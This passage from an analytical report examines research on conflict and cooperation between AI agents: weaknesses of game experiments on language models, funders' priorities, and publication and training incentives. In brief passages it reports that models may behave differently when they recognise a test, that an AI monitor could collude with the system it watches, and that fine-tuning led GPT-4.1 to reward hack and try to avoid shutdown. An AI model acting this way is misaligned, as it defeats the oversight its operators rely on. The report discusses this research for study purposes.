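If a deadline can change a model's behaviour this much, other details of the prompt might too, and an experimenter may end up measuring the wording instead of the model. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 seemed mostly unforgiving under their standard prompt, but began to forgive a defection once they mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes. *CoopEval* (2026), which tests ways of sustaining cooperation in four social dilemmas, however, cites earlier work that found older language models especially forgiving.

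Some of the reasoning Payne reports also came from his prompts. In scenarios about a rising power, his instructions said that the opportunity might not come again. The models repeated this, and he counts it as support for the theory that rising powers seize such moments. His briefing also described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and Gemini often wrote about the strategic value of unpredictability. GPT-5.2 never did, so the briefing alone does not explain why Gemini did.

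Experimenters can vary the wording of a game and report what changes. Akata and colleagues relabelled the options, changed their order, replaced points with dollars or coins, and presented the same game as a cooking competition or a joint project. GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly all of these versions, though less so in two that used coins. This is also modest evidence for Oesterheld and Conitzer's assumption that agents treat games with the same structure alike. Affonso planned similar checks on cover stories and goals but did not run them at scale, so his results on newer models could still depend on the wording.

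A model's sensitivity to its conditions can be a finding in its own right. A company that lets a model negotiate needs to know if a deadline or a stray phrase will make it more aggressive. But such a finding only shows how the model behaves under particular conditions, not that it is cooperative or aggressive in general.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Changing the wording helps less here, because the Prisoner's Dilemma appears in many textbooks, and a model trained on them can recognise it from the payoffs even if the options are called J and F. Akata et al. and Affonso both told their models that they were playing a game. Just as people who bluff at poker do not necessarily lie to their colleagues, a model that defects for points may not cheat a supplier.

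The direction of the bias is hard to guess. A model that suspects it is being evaluated might cooperate more to make a good impression, while one that recognises a nuclear crisis as fictional might escalate because nobody will die. Payne could investigate this using the roughly 780,000 words of reasoning his models wrote, by comparing the turns in which a model remarks that the crisis is a simulation with those in which it does not. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down, so the lack of a remark would be only weak evidence that it had not recognised one.

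A better experiment would embed the choice in ordinary work. For example, an agent could be handling a purchase, with real tools and a long message history, when it gets a chance to exploit the other party. This situation would be harder to recognise than a table of payoffs, but also harder to score.

### Results that expire

The journal version of Akata and colleagues' study appeared about two years after the preprint and still described GPT-4 as the largest current language model. By 2026, GPT-4's indifference to the last round was a poor guide to how Gemini 3 Pro behaved. Affonso found that behavior also changed between generations of the same company's models. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, while over three generations of Google's Gemini Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 28.5% and then 56.8%. OpenAI's model was therefore more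 cooperative than Google's in the oldest generation tested, but less cooperative in the newest.

Theory may stay relevant longer than experiments. If models become more like rational agents as they improve, theorems about rational agents will describe them more accurately, while experiments on older models will become irrelevant. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) offers some support, reporting that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, tend to free-ride in public goods games, as a selfish rational player would. But in Affonso's data, Anthropic's leading models cooperated about 70% of the time and its cheaper ones about 40%. The two groups faced different opponents here too, so this is weak evidence about capability, but it does not suggest that every developer's models are becoming more like the agents in the theorems.

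Experimenters mainly reply that although a score may become outdated, the same test can be rerun on newer models. GovSim's code is public, and other researchers have used it. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reused its fishery with four newer models and varied how the agents were related. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) used a GovSim commons to study self-government, and cites experiments with elected leaders and sanctions. Replications can still lag behind model releases. The four models in the fishery study were no longer among the strongest when it came out in August 2026.

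How much this matters depends on what the results are for. A company deciding whether to let a particular model negotiate can test that model now and its successor later. Researchers who are mainly worried about future systems need results that will still apply to them. Repeated tests can reveal trends, but the trends at OpenAI and Google ran in opposite directions, which makes it hard to extrapolate from either.

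### From simple games to deployment

Most real negotiations are nothing like a choice between two letters. Agents may have long memories and other dealings with each other, and they act for owners who can intervene. None of the four main experiments let models make credible commitments, which are central to the theory of AI conflict. Results from such games might not apply to real negotiations, even with perfect prompts and current models.

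Experimenters can defend simple games on the grounds that theory makes its most precise predictions there. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a theorist knows exactly what a selfish player should do, so any departure is informative. Payne's crises are far richer, but nobody has worked out the best strategy for them, and it is often unclear whether a surprising move was a mistake. Realism therefore makes results harder to interpret. Many researchers now think it is worth the difficulty, and funders such as Schmidt Sciences, in *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, are asking for realistic testbeds.

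A more elaborate simulation can still be wrong about the world. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) shows how a stricter check might work. The study calibrated language models until they reproduced the overall pattern of human choices in earlier experiments, then registered predictions for new versions of the games before anyone had collected the data. The models stood in for people, but the same procedure could apply to AI agents. Researchers would use a testbed to predict how often a model's purchasing negotiations will break down, then compare the prediction with records of actual purchases. The companies that run the agents hold most of those records, so outside researchers would need their help.

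## What kinds of multi-agent safety research do funders ask for?

Most funders of multi-agent safety research now want work on agents like those companies already deploy. They invite some theory, but usually only if it leads to something researchers can measure or build. Two British programmes fund mathematics and economics more readily, though neither focuses mainly on conflict between AI systems.

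### The joint call of June 2026

In June 2026, five organisations offered up to $10 million for research on large numbers of interacting agents with different owners (Cooperative AI Foundation, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, 2026). The funders were the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org (Google's charitable arm) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government body that funds ambitious research. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million over one or two years. The funders planned to announce awards in autumn 2026 and do not seem to have published any yet.

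The call's funders asked for work in four areas: realistic testbeds, the science of agent networks, the infrastructure that agents use to interact, and oversight. Schmidt Sciences, which manages the call, particularly emphasized testbeds because progress in the other areas would be hard to evaluate or compare without them.

The funders will not pay for purely conceptual or philosophical work with no technical elements or plausible path to implementation. A theorem about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) would probably be eligible under that rule, since a proof is presumably technical. But the funders also exclude "toy systems", such as repeated games with a short list of moves, unless the applicant has a credible method for extending the results to agents that converse, use tools and remember. The game of 40s and 60s and Oesterheld and Conitzer's dispute over the desert are both toy systems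 in this sense.

Many experiments would also fail to meet the funders' criteria. Akata and colleagues' repeated games are toy systems, and the funders cite that study as important progress with important limitations. The funders also rule out research on the safety of single agents, which includes most persona research. They won't fund methods for training an agent to cooperate that are evaluated only on that agent or on a pair of agents. A repeat of the 2026 test of surrogate goals would probably have to add a population of agents to qualify.

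The funders therefore exclude both theoretical and experimental work that is far from deployment, but this rule is harder on theorists. An experimenter who has studied two models in a simple game knows roughly how to make the setting more realistic. She can add tools, a longer history and more agents, then run it again, even if it is expensive. A theorist whose proof depends on two players with two moves each may not know whether a similar result holds for a thousand agents that talk, and finding out could be a separate research project.

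Even so, the call explicitly includes theory. In one item, Schmidt Sciences asks for formal definitions of collective agency, meaning the conditions under which a group of agents has goals or abilities of its own. It says some existing definitions require more observations than is feasible, and it wants new ones that researchers can apply in realistic settings.

In another item, much closer to research on AI conflict, the funders ask for ways to make credible commitments without an outside enforcer, for example by delegating to a sub-agent whose code the other side can check. They are especially interested in mutually conditional commitments, in which each party binds itself only if the other does the same. A could promise to accept a less destructive contest after a clash, provided that B's code contains the same promise. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé studied SPIs among programs that can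 respond to each other in this way, so they or their successors could plausibly apply. The funders also list Clifton's 2020 agenda as work the call builds on. They now mostly want the theory of commitment to produce something that works on real agents.

### How other calls treat theory

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) was an earlier and less restrictive call. The Foundation gave highest priority to understanding and evaluating AI systems' cooperation-relevant capabilities and tendencies. It cited technical research on avoiding the most severe conflicts involving AI systems as an example of work with large benefits.

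The Foundation also warned applicants against research that depends on properties of current systems that will probably change, because such work is less likely to stay relevant. This warning applies to many experiments on language models, but the Foundation's only example was theoretical analysis with very restrictive assumptions. An experimenter reading it would therefore have had less reason to worry than a theorist.

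The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, which describes one of the high-priority areas in detail, treats theory and experiment more equally. A propensity is something a system tends to do, such as taking revenge. The Foundation invites theorists to define these tendencies and argue about whether they are desirable, and experimenters to measure them. Theorists can also propose how training might produce a tendency such as spite, and experimenters can look for it in real systems. Experimenters must justify why their results should apply to advanced agents in complex settings, much as theorists must defend their assumptions.

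This is an opening for theory that gives experimenters something to measure, for example by working out what "vengeful" should mean for an AI system. It is not obvious that this area also covers whether two systems that are not vengeful at all can avoid making incompatible demands.

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, is blunter. Its *Request for Proposals* on multi-agent security prioritises practical implementations that people can test in real situations "rather than purely theoretical approaches". The topics include agents that find and enforce mutually beneficial deals, and mechanisms for credible commitment, which overlap heavily with the theory of SPIs. But the institute wants the mechanisms themselves more than analyses of them. Its examples of past grants include game environments, a method for detecting collusion and a platform for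 simulating conflict and cooperation. One grant supported doctoral research at Oxford, with no method specified.

### What the Cooperative AI Foundation has paid for

Calls for proposals show the priorities that funders present to applicants, which may differ from what they fund. The Cooperative AI Foundation also publishes its grants, so its calls can be roughly checked against them. It listed twelve grants in December 2024 (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024) and added five in July 2025 (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025).

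The table below sorts these grants by the main product in each grant's description. A grant is theoretical if that product is a definition, a formal model or a body of theory. It is experimental if the product is a benchmark or a measurement of trained agents, including agents that are not language models. "Methods" means new algorithms for training agents or combining their goals. "Other" covers studies of human judgement, help for human negotiators and policy work.

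| Grant and institution | Years | Amount | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, Carnegie Mellon | 2021–2025 | $500,000 | Theoretical |
| Machine learning in multi-agent settings, Oxford | 2021–2023 | £166,370 | Methods |
| Contest for cooperative agents, MIT | 2023–2024 | $134,175 | Experimental |
| Influencing how opponents learn, University College London | 2023 | £10,000 | Experimental |
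| Intention in cooperative AI, Cornell | 2023–2025 | $123,682 | Theoretical |
| Collective cooperative intelligence, Bonn | 2023–2025 | €172,000 | Theoretical |
| Negotiation in language models, Washington and Berkeley | 2023–2025 | $450,000 | Experimental |
| Robust cooperative systems, Harvard | 2024 | $140,000 | Methods |
| Policy aggregation, Harvard | 2024–2025 | $233,264 | Methods |
| How people judge helping and hindering, Stanford | 2024–2025 | $500,000 | Other |
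| Measuring cooperation among competing algorithms, Michigan | 2024–2026 | $347,424 | Experimental |
| Emergent norms for cooperation, Washington | 2024–2026 | $293,574 | Experimental |
| Adapting to new teams, New York University | 2024–2025 | $150,974 | Methods |
| Support for humanitarian negotiators, Harvard | 2024–2027 | $213,707 | Other |
| Spite and similar goals, Center on Long-Term Risk | 2025–2026 | £74,344 | Experimental |
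| Coercive capabilities, Uppsala | 2025–2026 | 639,830 kronor | Experimental |
| AI agents and international security, SIPRI | 2025 | 373,000 kronor | Other |

The grants total about $3.7 million, at $1.30 to the pound, $1.10 to the euro and ten kronor to the dollar. Seven experimental grants account for $1.4 million of this and three theoretical ones for $0.8 million. The four grants for methods total roughly $0.75 million, as do the three others.

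All three theoretical grants began in 2021 or 2023. Of the ten grants that began in 2024 or later, four are experimental and none is theoretical. The apparent shift away from theory depends on two close decisions about how to classify grants from 2024. The Harvard project on robust cooperation concerns games in which one player commits to a strategy before the others move, and aims to advance both theory and algorithms. The policy aggregation project draws on voting theory. If both counted as theoretical, theory would have two grants from after 2023 and a total of about $1.2 million, not far below the total for experiments.

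The oldest grant, which is also one of the two largest, helped Vincent Conitzer, Oesterheld's co-author, set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL). This grant accounts for over 60% of the money for theory. The Foundation has therefore supported the kind of theory that later calls leave less room for, but mostly through one large grant to one laboratory, which is a fragile basis for a field.

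The list is incomplete, because the Cooperative AI Foundation said in July 2025 that it had made four more grants that year but had not yet published them. If two of those were theoretical, the pattern since 2024 would look quite different. The Foundation also does not publish rejected proposals, so theorists may have applied and failed, or rarely applied. It is also hard to infer the Foundation's preferences from the size of its grants, because a benchmark for language models can require engineers and computing power that a proof does not.

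### How grant terms favour measurable output

Funders can favour experiments through their payment terms, without mentioning experiments at all. Under the joint call, Schmidt Sciences judges proposals partly on whether their milestones are well defined and achievable within one or two years. It pays for longer projects as a series of one-year gifts. Later payments are not guaranteed and depend largely on the team's progress towards the goals in its proposal. Foresight may also pay for larger projects in instalments, and asks for regular updates on progress against agreed milestones.

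These conditions are sensible ways to avoid wasting money, and an experimenter can meet them fairly easily. She might promise a testbed after six months, results for five models after a year and a comparison of ten models at the end. She will have something to report almost whatever she finds, because she can deliver a benchmark even if every model fails it.

A theorist faces a different pattern of risk. Suppose she has a 30% chance each year of proving something worth publishing, whatever happened the year before. She has a 70% chance of reaching her first annual review without a result. A funder that treated a publishable theorem as the only sign of progress would stop most of these projects after a year, even though each one it stopped would have had about a 66% chance of producing a result in the next three years.

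Funders need not be this strict. A theorist can report a special case or a counterexample that rules out her first idea, though only a reviewer who understands the subject can recognise this as progress. Theorists can also adapt by choosing safer questions. Whether an efficient method exists for finding an SPI is hard to settle, but the researcher knows in advance what an answer would look like. She knows much less about what would count as an answer to the question of what makes a commitment rational. Grant terms may therefore affect which theoretical questions people work on more than whether they do theory at all.

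Grant length also matters. The FOCAL grant ran from 2021 to 2025, while the Cooperative AI Foundation capped grants at two years in its 2025 call. A theorist could apply for a second grant, but she would have to persuade reviewers again, perhaps before the first had produced much.

The form of support can have a similar effect. Students selected for the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* will each get $7,000 a year for computing, conferences and research travel, but nothing for tuition or living costs. This may help experimenters, who need computing power, more than theorists, who mostly need their time paid for. The difference is probably small, because both can use the travel money and most doctoral students have another source of income.

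### Why funders prefer experiments

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) argues that foundational frameworks for multi-agent safety exist, but researchers lack tools to predict, measure and monitor sudden changes in how groups of agents behave. If this is right, a new testbed is more useful than another framework. The argument is strongest for behaviour that emerges in very large groups, which is hard to deduce from the behaviour of one agent. It is weaker for bargaining, where basic theoretical problems are still open, such as whether agents would keep to their original demands under a safe Pareto improvement (SPI).

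Funders also say they want to pay for work that would not happen otherwise. Schmidt Sciences and its partners ask applicants to identify a failure of markets, coordination or incentives that makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. Theory should do well on this criterion. A company that sells shopping agents has an obvious reason to test how they negotiate, but hardly any reason to pay for a theorem about commitments between systems that nobody has built. The same criterion gives funders a good argument for public testbeds, though not one against theory, because companies have little reason to share their tests or to study what happens when their agents meet a competitor's.

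The frankest account of what a funder wants is Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to 21 areas of technical AI safety research that it wanted to fund. Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.) The guide covers technical AI safety as a whole, not just interacting agents, but Open Philanthropy's preferences are relevant to anyone choosing between theory and experiment.

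Where possible, Open Philanthropy preferred researchers to answer questions about current language models with thorough experiments rather than mathematics. But some questions concern every input a model could receive, which is more than anyone can test. This problem will get worse as models become more capable, and researchers may also have reason to distrust what advanced systems tell them. Open Philanthropy therefore invited theoretical work on what neural networks tend to learn, provided that researchers checked their claims against real networks and avoided unrealistic assumptions. It also named methods for estimating very rare misbehaviour as a favourite topic for people with strong theoretical backgrounds.

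Open Philanthropy held conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI to a higher standard. It wrote that the topic's intellectual appeal had historically been "out of proportion to its tractability", and that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. It advised applicants considering more than one area to choose a different one.

Those two reasons point to different explanations of the shift towards experiments. A funder is right to be wary of conceptual work if it has tended to produce little. But a funder that can't tell good conceptual work from bad will turn down some good proposals even when the topic is productive. Open Philanthropy gave both reasons together, so its higher standard doesn't clearly support either explanation over the other. It does show that at least one major funder saw the difficulty of judging conceptual work as a problem for its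 own decisions.

This problem affects experimenters as well as theorists. Open Philanthropy attached the same warning, in nearly the same words, to the design of more transparent neural networks, an engineering topic in which applicants had to build a working language model. Experiments can also be hard to judge from outside, especially when the idea behind them is unfamiliar.

### Programmes that fund theory

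The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, took the opposite approach with its Alignment Project. The project's organisers wrote in its research agenda that they had deliberately focused on areas they thought the AI safety community was underrating. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* arranges these areas roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* puts information theory and cryptography at the theoretical end, followed by computational complexity and then economics and game theory.

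Some of the questions would suit a theorist of AI conflict well. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* asks which solution concepts apply to interactions between AI systems. A solution concept is a rule for deciding which outcomes to expect from a game. One common rule excludes threats that would hurt the threatener to carry out, because a rational player would back down. AISI points out that this rule may be too narrow for an AI that can credibly commit. A system that has bound itself to fight will fight even when it would rather not, so a theorist using the common rule would miss the threat. AISI also asks what agents could achieve if they could read some of each other's code, and cites Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2025 paper as previous work.

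AISI asks for a different reason. Some safety methods rely on one AI system to monitor another, and they fail if the two collude. The ability to make binding promises might help rival systems avoid a fight, but it could also help a dangerous system and its monitor deceive their owners. The Alignment Project's stated aim is to reduce the risks from misaligned systems, not from conflict between aligned ones. A researcher could use this money to study commitment, but might have to justify the project by its use in oversight.

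UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the programme received over 800 applications and has £27 million in total funding, roughly $35 million at the rate used above. That is more than three times the size of the joint call, though it covers all of alignment. One award went to a team including Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, prominent economists who study how rules and information shape behaviour. The team will examine, among other things, how people could influence AI systems by deciding what the systems remember. The announcement describes only three of the 60 projects, so it does not show how much of the money went to game theory or complexity theory.

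On the project's website, UK AISI quotes two of the project's advisers on the value of proofs. Andrea Lincoln says provable guarantees are appropriate when a solution has to withstand optimization pressure, and Shafi Goldwasser says they matter because AI is an attractive target for attack. Experiments cannot easily offer the same assurance, because a hundred successful tests provide little evidence about the case that an adversary searching for weaknesses will eventually find. The same argument applies to bargaining when one side benefits from making the other's safeguards fail. However, a provable guarantee holds only when its assumptions do.

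AISI's terms are at least as strict as other funders'. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* tells applicants to offer clear, tangible outputs and says that AISI pays monthly in arrears, based on milestone reports. A final evaluation checks whether the project met its agreed goals. AISI still chose a project on economic theory, which suggests that such terms do not exclude theorists, at least when the funder has said that it wants them and has people who can judge their work. Schmidt Sciences and ARIA support this fund as well as the joint call, so they evidently do not object to theory in general.

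The programme has not become a regular source of funding. UK AISI had expected to reopen applications in summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely. AISI does expect to offer other academic grants.

ARIA's Scaling Trust programme, worth nearly £50 million, is closer to the multi-principal setting because it concerns agents that coordinate securely on behalf of different people. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, its separate track for fundamental theory has started with two teams working on cryptography and complexity theory, while its track for building tools lists seven projects. One of the theory subjects is "self-proving" models, which learn to give a checkable proof with each answer. This could eventually help an agent prove facts about itself to a counterpart that does not trust it, and so make some commitments credible, but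 it would not help the agent decide which commitments to make.

ARIA also funds category theory and formal verification through another programme, Safeguarded AI, which has a budget of £59 million, according to Transformer. Public money for mathematics in AI safety is therefore not especially scarce in Britain, but little of it so far is explicitly for the mathematics of bargaining. Scaling Trust is still accepting proposals for its theory track and awards grants every quarter, so a bargaining theorist could apply now if she could present her work as a contribution to secure coordination.

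## Is experimental work easier to publish and to staff?

Reviewers do not seem to favor experimental papers. At the one large machine-learning conference where outsiders can check review outcomes, theoretical papers do about as well as experiments on language models, and much better in one area. But experimenters can finish more papers, and more researchers are ready to build on their results. Experimenters have an even larger advantage in training new people.

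### Acceptance rates

Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, which review full papers much as journals do. Three of the largest are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and NeurIPS. All three reject roughly three papers in four. ICLR accepted 27.4% of submissions in 2026 (ICLR, 2026), and ICML accepted 27% in 2025 (ICML, 2025). NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives 24.5% for the conference's main track.

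Acceptance rates by subject are available only for ICLR, which publishes the reviews of papers it rejects. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), a study of reviewers who use language models, counts 5,275 accepted papers but only 251 rejected ones in the public records of NeurIPS 2025, and ICML's records are just as skewed toward accepted papers.

In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) sorted 50,289 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 into topics by title and abstract. They did not separate theory from experiments, but two of their topics can serve as rough stand-ins for theory because researchers often prove theorems about them. These are gradient descent (the standard method of training neural networks) and bandits (problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards). The table compares them with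 three topics on language models, where most papers are experimental. A paper can belong to several topics.

| Topic | Accepted, 2025 | Accepted, 2026 | Submissions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 36.4% | 34.9% | 275 |
| Bandits | 34.3% | 32.9% | 76 |
| Language-model agents | 29.9% | 26.1% | 318 |
| Language models as judges | 41.7% | 29.1% | 230 |
| Test-time scaling (more computation per answer) | 55.9% | 37.5% | 323 |
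| All ICLR papers | 32.2% | 28.5% | 18,790 |

The overall rate for 2026 is slightly above the official one because Xu and colleagues left out papers that never went through full review.

Papers on gradient descent and bandits had above-average acceptance rates in both years. Papers on language-model agents, the topic closest to experiments on AI conflict, had a below-average rate. The differences are modest, and with only 76 papers on bandits, chance could move that topic's rate by five percentage points. Xu and colleagues also found that acceptance rates often differ between topics for reasons that reviewers' scores do not capture. Among papers from 2026 with an average score of about 5 out of 10, the typical gap between two topics was about six points. The figures therefore don't suggest that reviewers penalise theory, but they are only weak evidence that reviewers prefer it.

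*From Replication to Redesign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows a more direct comparison because it reports 2024 acceptance rates by the conference's own subject areas. Reviewers accepted 50% of papers in learning theory and 30% in "societal considerations", the area that included AI safety, compared with about 31% of all papers.

An acceptance rate covers only submitted papers. If theorists wait until a proof is complete, while experimenters send in anything that looks publishable, theory will have the higher rate even if reviewers apply the same standard to both. Xu and colleagues warn that they cannot tell from their data which topics have the better papers. The 2026 figures also come from an unusual year, in which someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing software and released the names of authors and reviewers. The organisers reset the scores and gave each paper a new area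 chair, the person who weighs the reviews. ICLR reports that decisions still followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years.

Much of the theory in AI conflict research is conceptual argument, which, unlike a theorem about gradient descent, gives referees no proof to check. Conceptual papers rarely suit a main conference track. NeurIPS opened a separate track for position papers in 2025 and reports accepting 40 of 496, or about 8%. The organisers attribute the low rate to the format and their plans for a pilot year, so it may rise. Conceptual researchers can post their arguments online instead, as DiGiovanni often does, but then they have no acceptance to show employers who don't know the subject.

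Benchmarks are perhaps the most typical product of experimental work, and they are no easier to publish. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) reports that the Datasets and Benchmarks track accepted 25.3% of submissions in 2024, compared with 25.8% for the main track.

If reviewers have a bias, it may be towards new subjects. Xu and colleagues compared ten fast-growing topics, all on language models or other generative models, with ten established topics that had stopped growing quickly. In 2026 the fast-growing topics had an average acceptance rate of 32.5% and the established ones 24.6%, although their median scores were almost the same. The established topics include much experimental work, such as research on convolutional networks (an older design for recognising images), which had a rate of 16.1%. Experimenters may therefore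 benefit from choosing a fashionable subject, but not from doing experiments as such. Language-model agents, though one of the ten growing topics, had the lowest acceptance rate among them in both 2025 and 2026. Xu and colleagues treat this pattern as a hypothesis, since the newer topics may simply have attracted better papers.

Reviewers' use of language models could change this. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare ICLR 2024 papers two at a time and combined its verdicts into a ranking. If it had accepted the same total number of papers as people did, the model would have accepted 12% of the learning theory papers, compared with 50% for people, and 56% of the robotics papers, compared with 32%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may have picked up a bias toward practical work from its training text, or that it could not follow the mathematics. Some reviewers already use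 language models. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* classifies 15.5% of the ICLR 2024 reviews it examined as written with a language model's help. But a reviewer can overrule the model's draft, and newer models are much better at mathematics than GPT-4o mini was, so theory papers may well fare no worse than they do now.

### More papers and more readers

Researchers submitted 107 papers on language-model agents to ICLR in 2025 and 318 in 2026. The acceptance rate fell, but the number of accepted papers rose from about 32 to about 83. Accepted papers on gradient descent went from 95 to 96. A conference can accept a growing share of experimental papers even while its reviewers are slightly harder on them than on theory, because the shift happens before review, when researchers decide what to write.

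Speed may be part of that decision. Suppose an experimenter finishes three papers in the time a theorist needs for one, and that the experimenter's papers face the 2026 acceptance rate for agents while the theorist's faces the rate for gradient descent. If the decisions are independent, the experimenter has about a 60% chance of at least one acceptance, and the theorist has 35%. To match the experimenter's chance with one paper, the theorist would need a far higher acceptance rate than any in the table. By the end of a doctorate, the experimenter would probably have the stronger publication record, despite the lower acceptance rate. The three-to-one ratio is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out resubmissions, which would help both of them.

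Citations depend on how many other researchers are working on something close enough to need the paper. Applied work may attract slightly more of them than theory. Zhang and colleagues ran their ranking in two versions. One had to accept the same share of papers from each subject area as human reviewers had, while the other had no such limit and accepted much less theory. Papers accepted by the unrestricted version averaged 20.0 citations, compared with 19.0 for the restricted version. That difference is only about 5%, though, and the versions also accepted different shares of papers from areas unrelated to theory.

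The difference is probably larger in AI conflict research. A new result on fine-tuning has thousands of potential users, while one on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) has very few because hardly anyone else is writing about them. The SPI paper would be cited less even if every specialist read it and thought it excellent.

### Two papers from the Center on Long-Term Risk

Two papers with authors from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) illustrate how publication differs for theory and experiment. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé posted the theoretical paper, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, in March 2024. It then went to AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems, and CLR lists it under 2025. Betley, Tan and colleagues posted the experimental paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, in 2025. ICML accepted it that year, and a longer version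 appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Formal review was not dramatically slower for the theoretical paper.

By contrast, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) itself all followed up *Emergent Misalignment*. CLR's follow-up, *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) by Taylor, Chua and colleagues, replaced the insecure code with about a thousand examples of harmless tasks, such as writing poetry, in which a model reward hacks by exploiting flawed scoring rules. After this training, GPT-4.1 also produced fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down. Another study listed by CLR trained GPT-4.1 only on unpopular tastes in music and architecture, and 15.9% of its answers to the original test questions were misaligned. CLR's researchers then helped to develop inoculation prompting as a remedy. According to CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), Anthropic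 found that it also prevents the misalignment that comes from reward hacking.

Each of these studies could start by changing the training examples and asking the questions again. Nobody can follow up a theorem so mechanically. The natural follow-up to the SPI paper is to ask why a capable agent might still refuse an SPI. A 2026 post from CLR describes three obstacles: an SPI may tempt agents to demand more, agreeing to one may affect how aggressive an agent looks, and the parties may disagree over which SPI to adopt. Taking this further requires a new argument about one of these obstacles.

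Comparing two papers chosen after their outcomes were known cannot prove that experiments fare better in general. *Emergent Misalignment* was included because it became famous, which most experiments do not. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lists ten language-model experiments for 2025 and 2026 and names a conference or journal for only three, two of which are the ICML and *Nature* versions of *Emergent Misalignment*. It also names one for one of its four theoretical pieces on bargaining from the same period. By this measure, CLR's theory did about as well as its experiments, although the numbers are tiny. Some of the experiments may still be under review, and the theorists may never have submitted their posts anywhere.

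The two papers differ in more than method. *Emergent Misalignment* had eight authors and the SPI paper three. *Emergent Misalignment* also exposed a fault in the kind of model that laboratories were selling, so they had a good reason to care about it even if it was hard to follow up. A fairer test would take all of CLR's preprints from a given year, chosen before anyone knew which would succeed, and follow each for the same length of time.

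### Who trains newcomers

The imbalance is easier to see in training. The Center on Long-Term Risk says eight people started its summer fellowship in June 2026. Six are working on personas and one on broad strategy for reducing s-risks. The eighth is working on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), with Sauerberg as an outside mentor.

CLR's experimental team also led three projects, with 15 mentees in total, in SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. One project studied how models generalise beyond their training examples. Another built a benchmark for techniques that teach a model some traits and not others, and the third tried to improve inoculation prompting. CLR expects all three to lead to publications. Including the fellows, 21 newcomers worked on experiments and one worked on SPIs, though this counts a mentee on a short project the same as a fellow.

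Experiments suit group mentoring. With five mentees on a project, one can write test questions while another fine-tunes the models and a third checks the scoring. Their supervisor can see within days whether the code runs. An open conceptual problem is harder to divide, because deciding what the parts are is often most of the work. A beginner can also spend a month on a flawed argument because her supervisor didn't have an hour to refute it.

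None of this shows what newcomers would prefer to study. A programme can only offer places in subjects its mentors cover, so CLR would have had few SPI fellows even if most applicants had asked to work on SPI.

The same pattern appears in a sample of only three researchers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes three people it supported through two fellowships, MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) and PIBBSS, which looks for parallels between intelligence in nature and in machines. Either fellowship could easily support a theorist, but all three researchers worked on language models. One studied how norms of cooperation evolve among model agents that play economic games, another measured how much power such agents have in their environments, and the third tested how well models judge their own knowledge. Two of the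 three had the same mentor, so the sample may reflect one supervisor's interests as much as any wider trend.

Small differences in teaching capacity can grow quickly. Suppose a field starts with one experimental mentor and one theoretical mentor, that each experimental mentor trains five people a year and each theoretical mentor trains one, and that one trainee in five becomes a mentor the following year. After three years the field has eight experimental mentors and fewer than two theoretical ones, regardless of how important the questions are. Real growth would be slower because there wouldn't be jobs for everyone, but CLR has already hired one trainee, Daniel Tan, from the 2025 fellowship into its experimental team.

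Since May 2026 Tan has been on sabbatical with the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, another AI safety organisation, and the Center on Long-Term Risk says that this may become permanent. This is only one case, but experimenters probably do have more places to work than theorists. AI laboratories train and test models every day, so an applicant who has fine-tuned a model and measured the result can point to work that closely resembles the job, while a bargaining theorist first has to convince the laboratory that it needs her subject.

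A junior researcher who thinks SPIs matter more than personas could therefore still sensibly choose to work on personas, because she can take her skills elsewhere if AI conflict research runs out of money. Taylor made a version of this argument in 2024 on behalf of CLR's staff. However, CLR may then pay to train people whom other employers hire.

### Is there a shortage of theorists?

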